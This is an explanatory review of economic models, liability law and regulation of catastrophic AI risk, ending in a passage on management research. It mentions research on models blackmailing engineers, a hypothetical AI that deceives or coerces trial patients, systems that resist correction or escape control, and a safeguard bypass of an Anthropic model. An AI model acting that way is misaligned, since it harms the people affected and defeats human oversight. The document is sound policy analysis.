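*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses an economic model in which a new AI system will either kill everyone at once, with probability *δ*, or make the economy grow faster from then on. *U*₀ is the total well-being people can expect without the system, *U*₁ is the total if they use it and survive, and death counts as zero. Using the system makes sense only if (1 − *δ*) × *U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁. If using the system and surviving would raise total well-being by 10%, that limit is about 9%.

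How economists weigh growth against extinction depends on how much better life becomes as people grow richer. They describe this with a utility function, which converts a person's consumption into well-being. The most important number in the function is its curvature. At a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At any higher curvature, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

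Jones scales well-being using the value Americans place on their lives, which is about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times average consumption. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, a year's well-being is 6 + ln *c* at a curvature of 1 and 7 − 1/*c* at a curvature of 2. Both formulas give 6 today. If consumption rises a hundredfold, well-being rises to 10.6 under the first formula and 6.99 under the second.

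Jones assumes that the economy grows 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. Each future year counts for about 2% less than the one before, both because people may die before then and because they prefer benefits sooner. The result depends on curvature, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, total well-being is 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the largest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 350/550, or 36%. At a curvature of 2, the totals are 325 and 341.7, and the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

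The table gives Jones's results for the largest acceptable risk in several cases.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth is not worth a large risk of extinction, because it can only raise a year's well-being from 6 to 7. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), well-being has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and most research in the field uses a curvature above 1. But economists estimate curvature from ordinary decisions, such as how people save and work, and Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether the same curvature describes how people feel about the end of humanity.

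Jones also asks how long people should run an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction then equals the gain from 10% growth. With logarithmic utility, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. In SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, Jones calls it surprising that people with such preferences would accept those odds. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%.

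If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, even people with logarithmic utility should not start using AI, because a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption. Jones describes both rates as "completely made up", but moving from one to the other changes the optimal policy from 40 years of use to none. The model also implies that poor people should be more willing to take the risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. But AI that might kill everyone imposes the same risk on both.

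### Longer lives and the distant future

The last column of the table shows that if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the largest acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. More wealth adds little to the life of someone who already lives comfortably, but a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore accept a much larger chance of disaster than someone who expects it only to make people richer.

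Economists also have to decide how much future people count. They use a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. At 1% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for 37% of the same benefit today, and at 3% it counts for 5%. Part of the rate may reflect impatience, which many philosophers think should not affect how we value the lives of future people.

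Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the extinction risk people would accept, depending on what AI provides. If AI brings only wealth, in Jones's example of infinite wealth at a curvature of 2, a lower discount rate cuts the largest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. This limit approaches zero as the discount rate does, because people would be risking an endless future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

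These results assume that people must accept the gamble now or never. If research could make AI safer, it might be better to wait, because people could then gain the longer lives with less risk. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out this option. The model also assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

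### How a choice of scale changes the answer

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion than Jones. In one of their main examples, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and a misaligned system would kill everyone immediately. With logarithmic utility, a planner acting for humanity would accept a 45% risk. At a curvature of 1.5 the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

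Much of the difference from Jones comes from how the two models value a life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at a bare minimum of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the same calculation would give a limit on acceptable risk of about 16% instead of 0.28%. Their finding that people should accept almost no risk therefore depends heavily on a choice of scale unrelated to AI.

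They also examine disasters that come later, for example when a system that begins with good goals refuses to let people correct them. In the same example, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 42 years after AI took over. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner would require 196 years. The planner would accept this because, with discounting at 3%, everything after the 196th year makes up less than 0.3% of the total weight. Many people would consider this a good reason to reject the discount rate.

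Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that no such planner exists. A few company heads or politicians will probably decide whether to release a dangerous system. They may be unusually willing to take risks, and competition may make them feel forced to.

### What society should spend on safety

Economists also ask how much society should spend to make AI safer, assuming companies will build it anyway. Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US agencies use values of about that size when they write safety rules.

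Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the dollar value of a life to estimate what reducing AI risk is worth. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, this comes to 5–10% of income a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

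But $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, and spending may not remove all of it. In his main example, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

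Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions about the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, more than four times Goldman Sachs's estimate of US investment in AI in 2026. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

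For comparison, Jones notes that Americans in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, but concedes that this may not have been the right amount. People also knew fairly well how to avoid a virus, whereas nobody knows how much governments would reduce the risk from AI by spending a year's GDP on it. The model is good evidence that a 1% risk would justify far more than a token effort, though it only weakly supports any particular budget.

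Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make a similar case for preventing catastrophes in general. They argue that appeals to the value of the far future would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices by people now alive that a democratic government cannot impose. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do now.

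### Slow adoption when harm is irreversible

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. The disaster they consider is widespread damage, such as disinformation that undermines democracy, mass unemployment or cyberattacks, rather than extinction. If it happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. A school system that relies on chatbots, for example, might be unable to remove them after learning that they harm students.

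As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, a disaster comes at a rate of about 10% a year. After ten years without one, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. The best approach is therefore to begin with a few industries where the possible damage is small, and to expand faster as confidence grows.

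In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it can be best to adopt a more productive technology more slowly. They assume that more capable AI does more damage when something goes wrong. Faster growth also reduces the loss from waiting, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and a short delay hardly affects them. Their planner is risk-neutral, so this case for caution does not depend on the curved utility behind Jones's results.

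In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If that is impractical, a government could ban AI where it might do the most harm until the danger looks small enough. In a commentary, Gans (2024) suggests that governments should also make adoption easier to reverse, so that society can benefit sooner and still abandon the technology if necessary.

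The argument for waiting is weaker if economists would learn little from years without a disaster, which would be the case if the danger appears only when AI surpasses people. If the disaster rate in the example above were 1% a year instead of 10%, ten years without a disaster would lower the 20% estimate only to about 18%. An AI that takes control would also be hard to confine to the industries that had adopted it.

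### Why companies race

Companies may not slow down even if they agree that AI is dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

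When more than a critical number of firms are racing to build AGI, they all keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40%. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm gets no prize and still faces the 40% chance of losing 200, which is worth −80. A firm that expects someone to build AGI would therefore rather build it first.

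This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation, yet still invest billions. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Bueno de Mesquita says that such requests need not be purely public-spirited. A rule that slows every firm can benefit them all, even though a firm that slows down alone may lose. The exception is a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry.

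Economists usually favour more competition, but in this model it makes the outcome more dangerous. Some AI safety advocates want to limit companies' computing power, but this can increase the danger when there are few firms, because firms with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project might also help by giving private firms less reason to rush.

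To apply this advice, a government would have to know whether its industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number, which depends partly on how dangerous AGI is. Reducing the number of firms would also concentrate the industry's power, which many AI ethics researchers already consider the main problem. If the most important race is between countries, merging companies within one country might do little to slow it.

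### Probabilities from outside economics

One objection to all these models is that economics cannot supply the probability of a catastrophe. For estimates, Jones cites Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, and Growiec and Prettner list the personal estimates of well-known figures. A referee who rejected Growiec and Prettner's paper complained that its probabilities were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. Precise calculations can make such guesses look more reliable than they are.

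Growiec replies that the probabilities are subjective by design, since there are no past cases to measure. He adds that the paper's main argument does not depend on any particular estimate. The paper calculates the highest acceptable risk, which readers can compare with their own estimates. If that limit is 5%, someone who puts the risk at 10% should reject the gamble, and someone who puts it at 1% should accept it.

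This is a good defence of the models that calculate a limit, but it works less well for Jones's spending model, which needs a probability to produce a budget. With Jones's other main assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.24%. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the worried group. The model would therefore recommend no spending under the sceptics' estimate and an enormous amount under the worried group's, without giving either group a reason to change its estimate.

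Economists are uncertain about more than the probability of a catastrophe. Jones had to guess how well safety spending works, and the growth models assume that AI could raise growth to 10% or 30%, far above any rate in the historical record. An economist who expects 3% growth would find the benefits too small to justify much risk, but would probably also doubt that AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous.

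### Why journals resist these models

Growiec reports that journals rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* seven times without sending it to referees, although conference audiences had received it well. One of the journals, *Futures*, which publishes research on anticipating the future, said the topic was outside its scope. When another journal sent the paper out for review, the referees objected to its subjective probabilities, its abstract definition of alignment and its assumption that an AI takeover would be irreversible.

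Growiec offers several explanations. Economics journals prefer studies based on data, but data on AI describe systems that are already out of date, and no data exist on extinction. Editors may find the subject frightening, or think they have nothing to gain from publishing a prediction of extinction, since nobody would be alive to cite it if it came true. Referees also dislike unfamiliar models, so it is easier to publish a small change to an established one, even if its assumptions rule out the most important possibilities.

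*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, suggests another reason. Economists like to study trade-offs, in which people give up a little of one thing for a little more of another. Extinction is a corner solution, an outcome at the extreme end of the range, and the guide warns that papers about it might be hard to publish.

These accounts come from people who want more such research, and rejected authors are not neutral judges of referees. Some criticism of the paper would have been fair, since its strictest results depend on an implausibly high value of life. Journals do accept some of this research. The *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading journal, published Jones's first paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, and Growiec and Prettner thank an editor and two anonymous reviewers in the April 2026 version of their paper. A researcher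 who replied to Growiec's complaint had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections.

Slow publication matters more in this field than in most, because a model may be out of date before peer review ends. Jones wrote the spending paper for a conference on transformative AI whose organisers wanted the work to appear quickly. One organiser, the economist Anton Korinek, told a reporter in an article carried by DT Next, "There is some urgency to get things out."

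## Does the law treat advanced AI as a product, a dangerous activity or an agent?

The law has no category for machines that might cause a catastrophe, so lawyers have to fit advanced AI into an existing one, and the category determines the remedy. If AI is a product, its victims can claim compensation for a defect. If building it is a dangerous activity, they can claim without showing a defect. If it is an agent, someone has to be responsible for its conduct, much as an employer is for an employee's. These remedies come after the harm, which is too late for the worst disasters. California and the European Union have therefore written rules that apply before harm occurs, and in 2026 the US government treated two models as security goods and forced them off the market.

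According to Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI*, early legal writing on AI was mostly about what should happen when a machine replaces a person, such as a driver, a doctor or a judge. Lawyers could start from the rules for human drivers, but they have less to start from with a system that copies itself across the world's servers, because no person can do that.

### Defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses and any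 ability to keep learning after release.

Damage means death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) or the loss of property or data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data used for professional purposes. A company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or other national law.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because outsiders can rarely see why a model did something. Under the directive, if claimants show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This is a small step towards the reversed burden of proof that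 Bengio and colleagues want.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. The company's own ignorance is not enough, so AI developers cannot rely on this defence merely because they often cannot explain their own models. The test also covers the whole period in which the company controls the product, for instance because it can still release updates. Once researchers have published experiments in which models blackmail engineers, a developer can hardly call that kind of failure undiscoverable.

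In 2025, a US judge allowed a strict product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with its chatbots. The company argued that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treats the app as a product so far as the claims concern defects in the app, but not so far as they concern the ideas or expressions within it.

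The judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, because the ruling was only on whether the case could go ahead. It also leaves unclear how the law would treat catastrophic misuse. If a model explained how to grow a dangerous virus, its maker could argue that the harm came from an idea rather than a defect, and the victims could reply that the filter meant to block such answers was defective.

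### Dangerous activities

Without a defect, a victim usually has to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that declining to build the system does not count as such a precaution. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliable, the victim may be unable to identify one that does.

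Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. US courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares developing frontier AI, the most capable systems, to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

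The liability rule affects whether a company releases a system at all. Suppose a release will do $50 million of harm on average and no reasonable precaution would prevent it. Under negligence the company pays nothing, while under strict liability it pays $50 million on average, so it has a reason to wait until it can make the system safer.

It is debatable whether frontier AI fits the doctrine. Using AI is now common, but few developers train the most capable models. The risk is harder to establish because computer scientists disagree about it, and a court would have to resolve their dispute. Someone who sees AI as normal technology would say that reasonable care is enough. A state legislature could avoid the dispute by applying strict liability to specified kinds of AI harm. It could also announce the rule in advance, whereas courts can only decide the cases that people bring.

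### Agents without intentions

In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, who may have to pay for what the agent does. An AI system can be an agent in this sense even if it has no goals of its own.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from a gap in the many laws that depend on what a person intended or knew. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A chatbot has no knowledge or intention in the human sense, so if it invents a criminal record for the politician, its maker might escape liability.

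They propose two remedies that the law already uses for people and companies. Courts can presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can ignore intention and ask whether its designers and users took reasonable care. A person who uses an AI system in place of a human agent should not owe a lower duty of care. For example, if the law demands the highest standard of care from a human financial adviser, a company that uses a program to give financial advice should have to meet the same standard.

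Ayres and Balkin disregard what the program "meant" because tests of intention mainly protect human freedom. If people could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake, they might keep quiet about things worth saying. A program has no such fear, but the companies that run it do, and a company that might have to pay for every crime its chatbot invents could block the chatbot from discussing real ones. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that rules can discourage useful innovation, and they prefer negligence for defamation partly because it is flexible.

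Ayres and Balkin call AI programs agents, but they treat the invented criminal record much like a defective product. They ask whether the designers chose the training data carefully, tested the model, built filters and warned users. They hold that humans are always "the real parties in interest", so their view is close to the tool framing. Other legal scholars focus more on the agent itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to design agents that obey human laws. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person.

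This approach works well when a company uses AI for its own business. It works less well if a system escapes everyone's control, because the system no longer acts on anyone's behalf. Victims could still sue the developer for careless design or training, but they would again have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

### Why lawsuits fail in the worst cases

A lawsuit needs a victim, a defendant that can pay and a court, and human extinction would leave none of them. Damages from even a much smaller disaster could exceed what any company can pay. If an AI system killed a million people, the loss would be $10 trillion at the $10 million per life that US agencies use in safety rules. A company worth $500 billion could pay a twentieth of that. It would lose no more in a disaster ten times as large, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the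 larger one. The EU directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but these schemes don't make companies more careful.

Compensation also comes only after harm. That is acceptable when accidents are frequent and small, because companies learn from each payment what to avoid. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the threat of having to pay must deter companies in advance, and it is a weak deterrent to a company that knows it could never pay in full.

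### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, as punishment and to deter others. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a new use for them. If an AI system causes an accident that courts can handle, the company would also pay for the uninsurable catastrophe it had risked.

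Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill. The patients can sue, and the case shows that the system was misaligned. A similar system with broader goals might have done far more damage. Work that prevents this accident would probably also make a larger one less likely.

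Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, about a year of world output. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. The company will never pay that amount after a catastrophe, so it has to pay after the accident. Only one such system in a hundred causes the accident, so the payment has to be 100 times the expected loss, or $10 billion, which is also 100 times the compensation for the accident.

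The general formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which Weil wrote to enlist researchers' help:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff. *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate ($100 million in the example), *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation (also $100 million), and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that courts could compensate ($1 million, or 1% of $100 million). The last fraction matters only when a system can cause several kinds of accident, because with one kind it is 1. *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average for all the accidents.

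The award is very sensitive to the estimated probabilities.

| Chance of the $100 million accident | Chance of the $100 trillion loss | Punitive damages after the accident | Multiple of the compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | $1 billion | 10 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | $10 billion | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | $100 billion | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | 10,000 |

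The third row shows how the formula discourages a company from making small accidents rarer without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Such a company faces a larger award for each small accident, so on average it pays as much in punitive damages as before. But it gains if it eliminates small accidents entirely, or if the award exceeds what it can pay. A company worth $500 billion could not pay the award in the last row, which brings back the problem that punitive damages were meant to solve.

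Weil also suggests measuring *C*ₜ by the harm the system actually did, which is easier for a jury. In the example, this would make *C*ₜ $100 million and reduce the award to $100 million. Since the accident happens only 1% of the time, the company would then pay $1 million on average for a risk of $100 million. Weil's stated aim is to make companies expect to pay for all the harm they risk, and this would require juries to use the harm expected before the accident.

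They would also have to estimate *N*. Weil proposes that testers estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, the probability that the system could follow it and then the probability that it would. Juries should use what a reasonable developer could have known at the time of training or release, and ignore the fact that an accident later happened. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest how hard this would be. A jury might have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 100, and its award would vary by the same factor depending on which expert it believed.

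US law presents further obstacles. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award 145 times the compensation and said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple would be lawful. In the example, a multiple of nine would allow $900 million instead of $10 billion, and the company would pay for only 9% of the catastrophic risk on average. Courts may consider harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused, which could support Weil's proposal. But in 2007 the Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that would include nearly all the victims of a catastrophe.

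Weil therefore considers legislation more likely to succeed than lawsuits, although a statute could not override the Constitution. Legislation could also require companies to buy liability insurance before they train or release a powerful system, with more cover for more dangerous abilities. In the example, an insurer that expected to pay both the compensation and the $10 billion in punitive damages would charge at least $101 million. A reckless company would then have to convince a more cautious insurer that its system was safe. A $100 million tax before release would have the same average effect as the punitive damages without waiting for an accident, provided the government trusted the estimate.

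The proposal also depends on accidents that give warning before a catastrophe. Replying to a reader, Weil conceded that it would not work well if companies expected few such accidents. If a system behaved perfectly until it could take control, courts would have no earlier case to judge. Insurance would still give companies some reason for caution, because they would have to buy it before anything went wrong, but an insurer that expected no lawsuits would charge very little.

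Some legal scholars therefore give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil argues mainly against them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), replying that liability directly addresses the central problem that companies impose risks on others without paying for them.

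### How statutes define a catastrophe

A regulator that acts before any harm occurs has to decide which risks count. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

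Some of the statute's wording avoids the question of what an AI system intends. A system's unsupervised conduct counts if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "had [it] been committed by a human". This resembles Ayres and Balkin's proposal that the law assign intentions to programs that have none.

The threshold of 50 people was a political choice. An earlier version set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Both figures are far below Grey and Segerie's threshold of 800 million people, so a company can report a catastrophic risk in California without suggesting that humanity is in danger. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage, which excludes the crash that worries many economists. The words "single incident" also exclude most of the slow decline that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

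SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report its risk assessments when it releases a model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* estimates that five to eight companies are large enough for these rules to apply. The statute gives officials no power to block a release. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $10 billion in Weil's framework, but the state can collect it without waiting for an accident.

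The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the Act's definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. The Act's preamble mentions self-copying models as well as discriminatory content and threats to democracy.

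The taxonomy used the definition to review 86 academic documents and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage and concentrated power. It did not assess how likely any of them were. The European definition therefore includes much of what concerns both AI safety and AI ethics researchers. For example, a hiring model that discriminated against millions of people could pose a systemic risk under the European definition without posing a catastrophic one under California's. A broad definition is less likely to exclude a disaster that develops slowly, but it gives companies less guidance about which risk to reduce first.

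### Models as security goods

Governments have long restricted exports of weapons and sensitive technology, and they can do so before anyone misuses them. The US government applied this approach to AI models on 2 June 2026 in a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It disclaims any mandatory licensing. It also directs agencies to identify the relevant models by a classified test of their hacking abilities, so a model with hidden goals but modest hacking skills might fall outside the framework.

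Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export them or provide them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the licence requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

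The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a method that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities, which makes the order hard to explain on technical grounds alone.

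It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving someone a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, probably qualifies. But a user who types a question receives only an answer, not the weights, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code.

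Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). An official later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after Anthropic's experience no developer could regard such requests as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June.

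The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Secret rules make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government letting one party's national committee use a new model before an election while excluding the other's.

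An essay in Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need authority from an existing or new statute. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a statute with clear standards and a defined process. Licensing may also raise free speech questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build the constitutional protections into any licensing system either way.

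The dispute shows that treating models as security goods gives a government far more power before a disaster than product liability or SB 53 does. The government withdrew two models worldwide without needing a victim or a proven defect. The lack of these requirements also makes the power easy to misuse. The dispute provides little information about misalignment, since the government's stated concern was what people might do with the models.

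### Whether to wait for evidence

Critics of regulating AI before it causes harm argue that uncertain risks are a poor basis for rules. They add that regulators who have never seen an AI catastrophe may require the wrong precautions, and that an expensive licence protects established companies from new competitors. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, prefers standards "shaped by practitioners rather than regulators" and revised as results come in. Kaminski, who does not oppose regulation in general, warns that treating AI law as risk regulation "comes with baggage".

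They can also point out that existing law has adapted. A court applied product liability to a chatbot app, the EU added software to its liability rules, and Ayres and Balkin show how courts could deal with programs that have no intentions. None of this required agreement on the probability of extinction. The argument is strong for defamation, faulty software and most ordinary accidents, because courts see many such cases and can correct their mistakes.

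The argument for letting courts refine standards through experience is much weaker for a disaster that leaves no second chance, because the experience would come too late. Courts are also slow even when there are victims. Garcia's lawsuit, filed in 2024, had reached only a preliminary ruling by May 2025, while AI companies often replace their best models within months. Waiting is also a decision under uncertainty, and it leaves the risk with the public until someone proves that the risk exists.

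This reply supports some rules better than others. A permanent ban on a type of model would need good evidence that it was dangerous, but a duty to report incidents imposes little burden and produces the evidence that critics want. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year, and another state department must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers.

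## Why does management research say so little about AI catastrophe, and what does it add?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write their own plans for managing catastrophic risks and follow them, so a lot depends on how those companies are run. Management scholars, who study such questions, have written little about AI catastrophe, apparently because they mostly study firms that adopt AI rather than the few that build it. Their most useful contribution comes from older research on industrial disasters, which explains how competent, well-meaning people can let a catastrophe happen.

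### AI as something firms adopt

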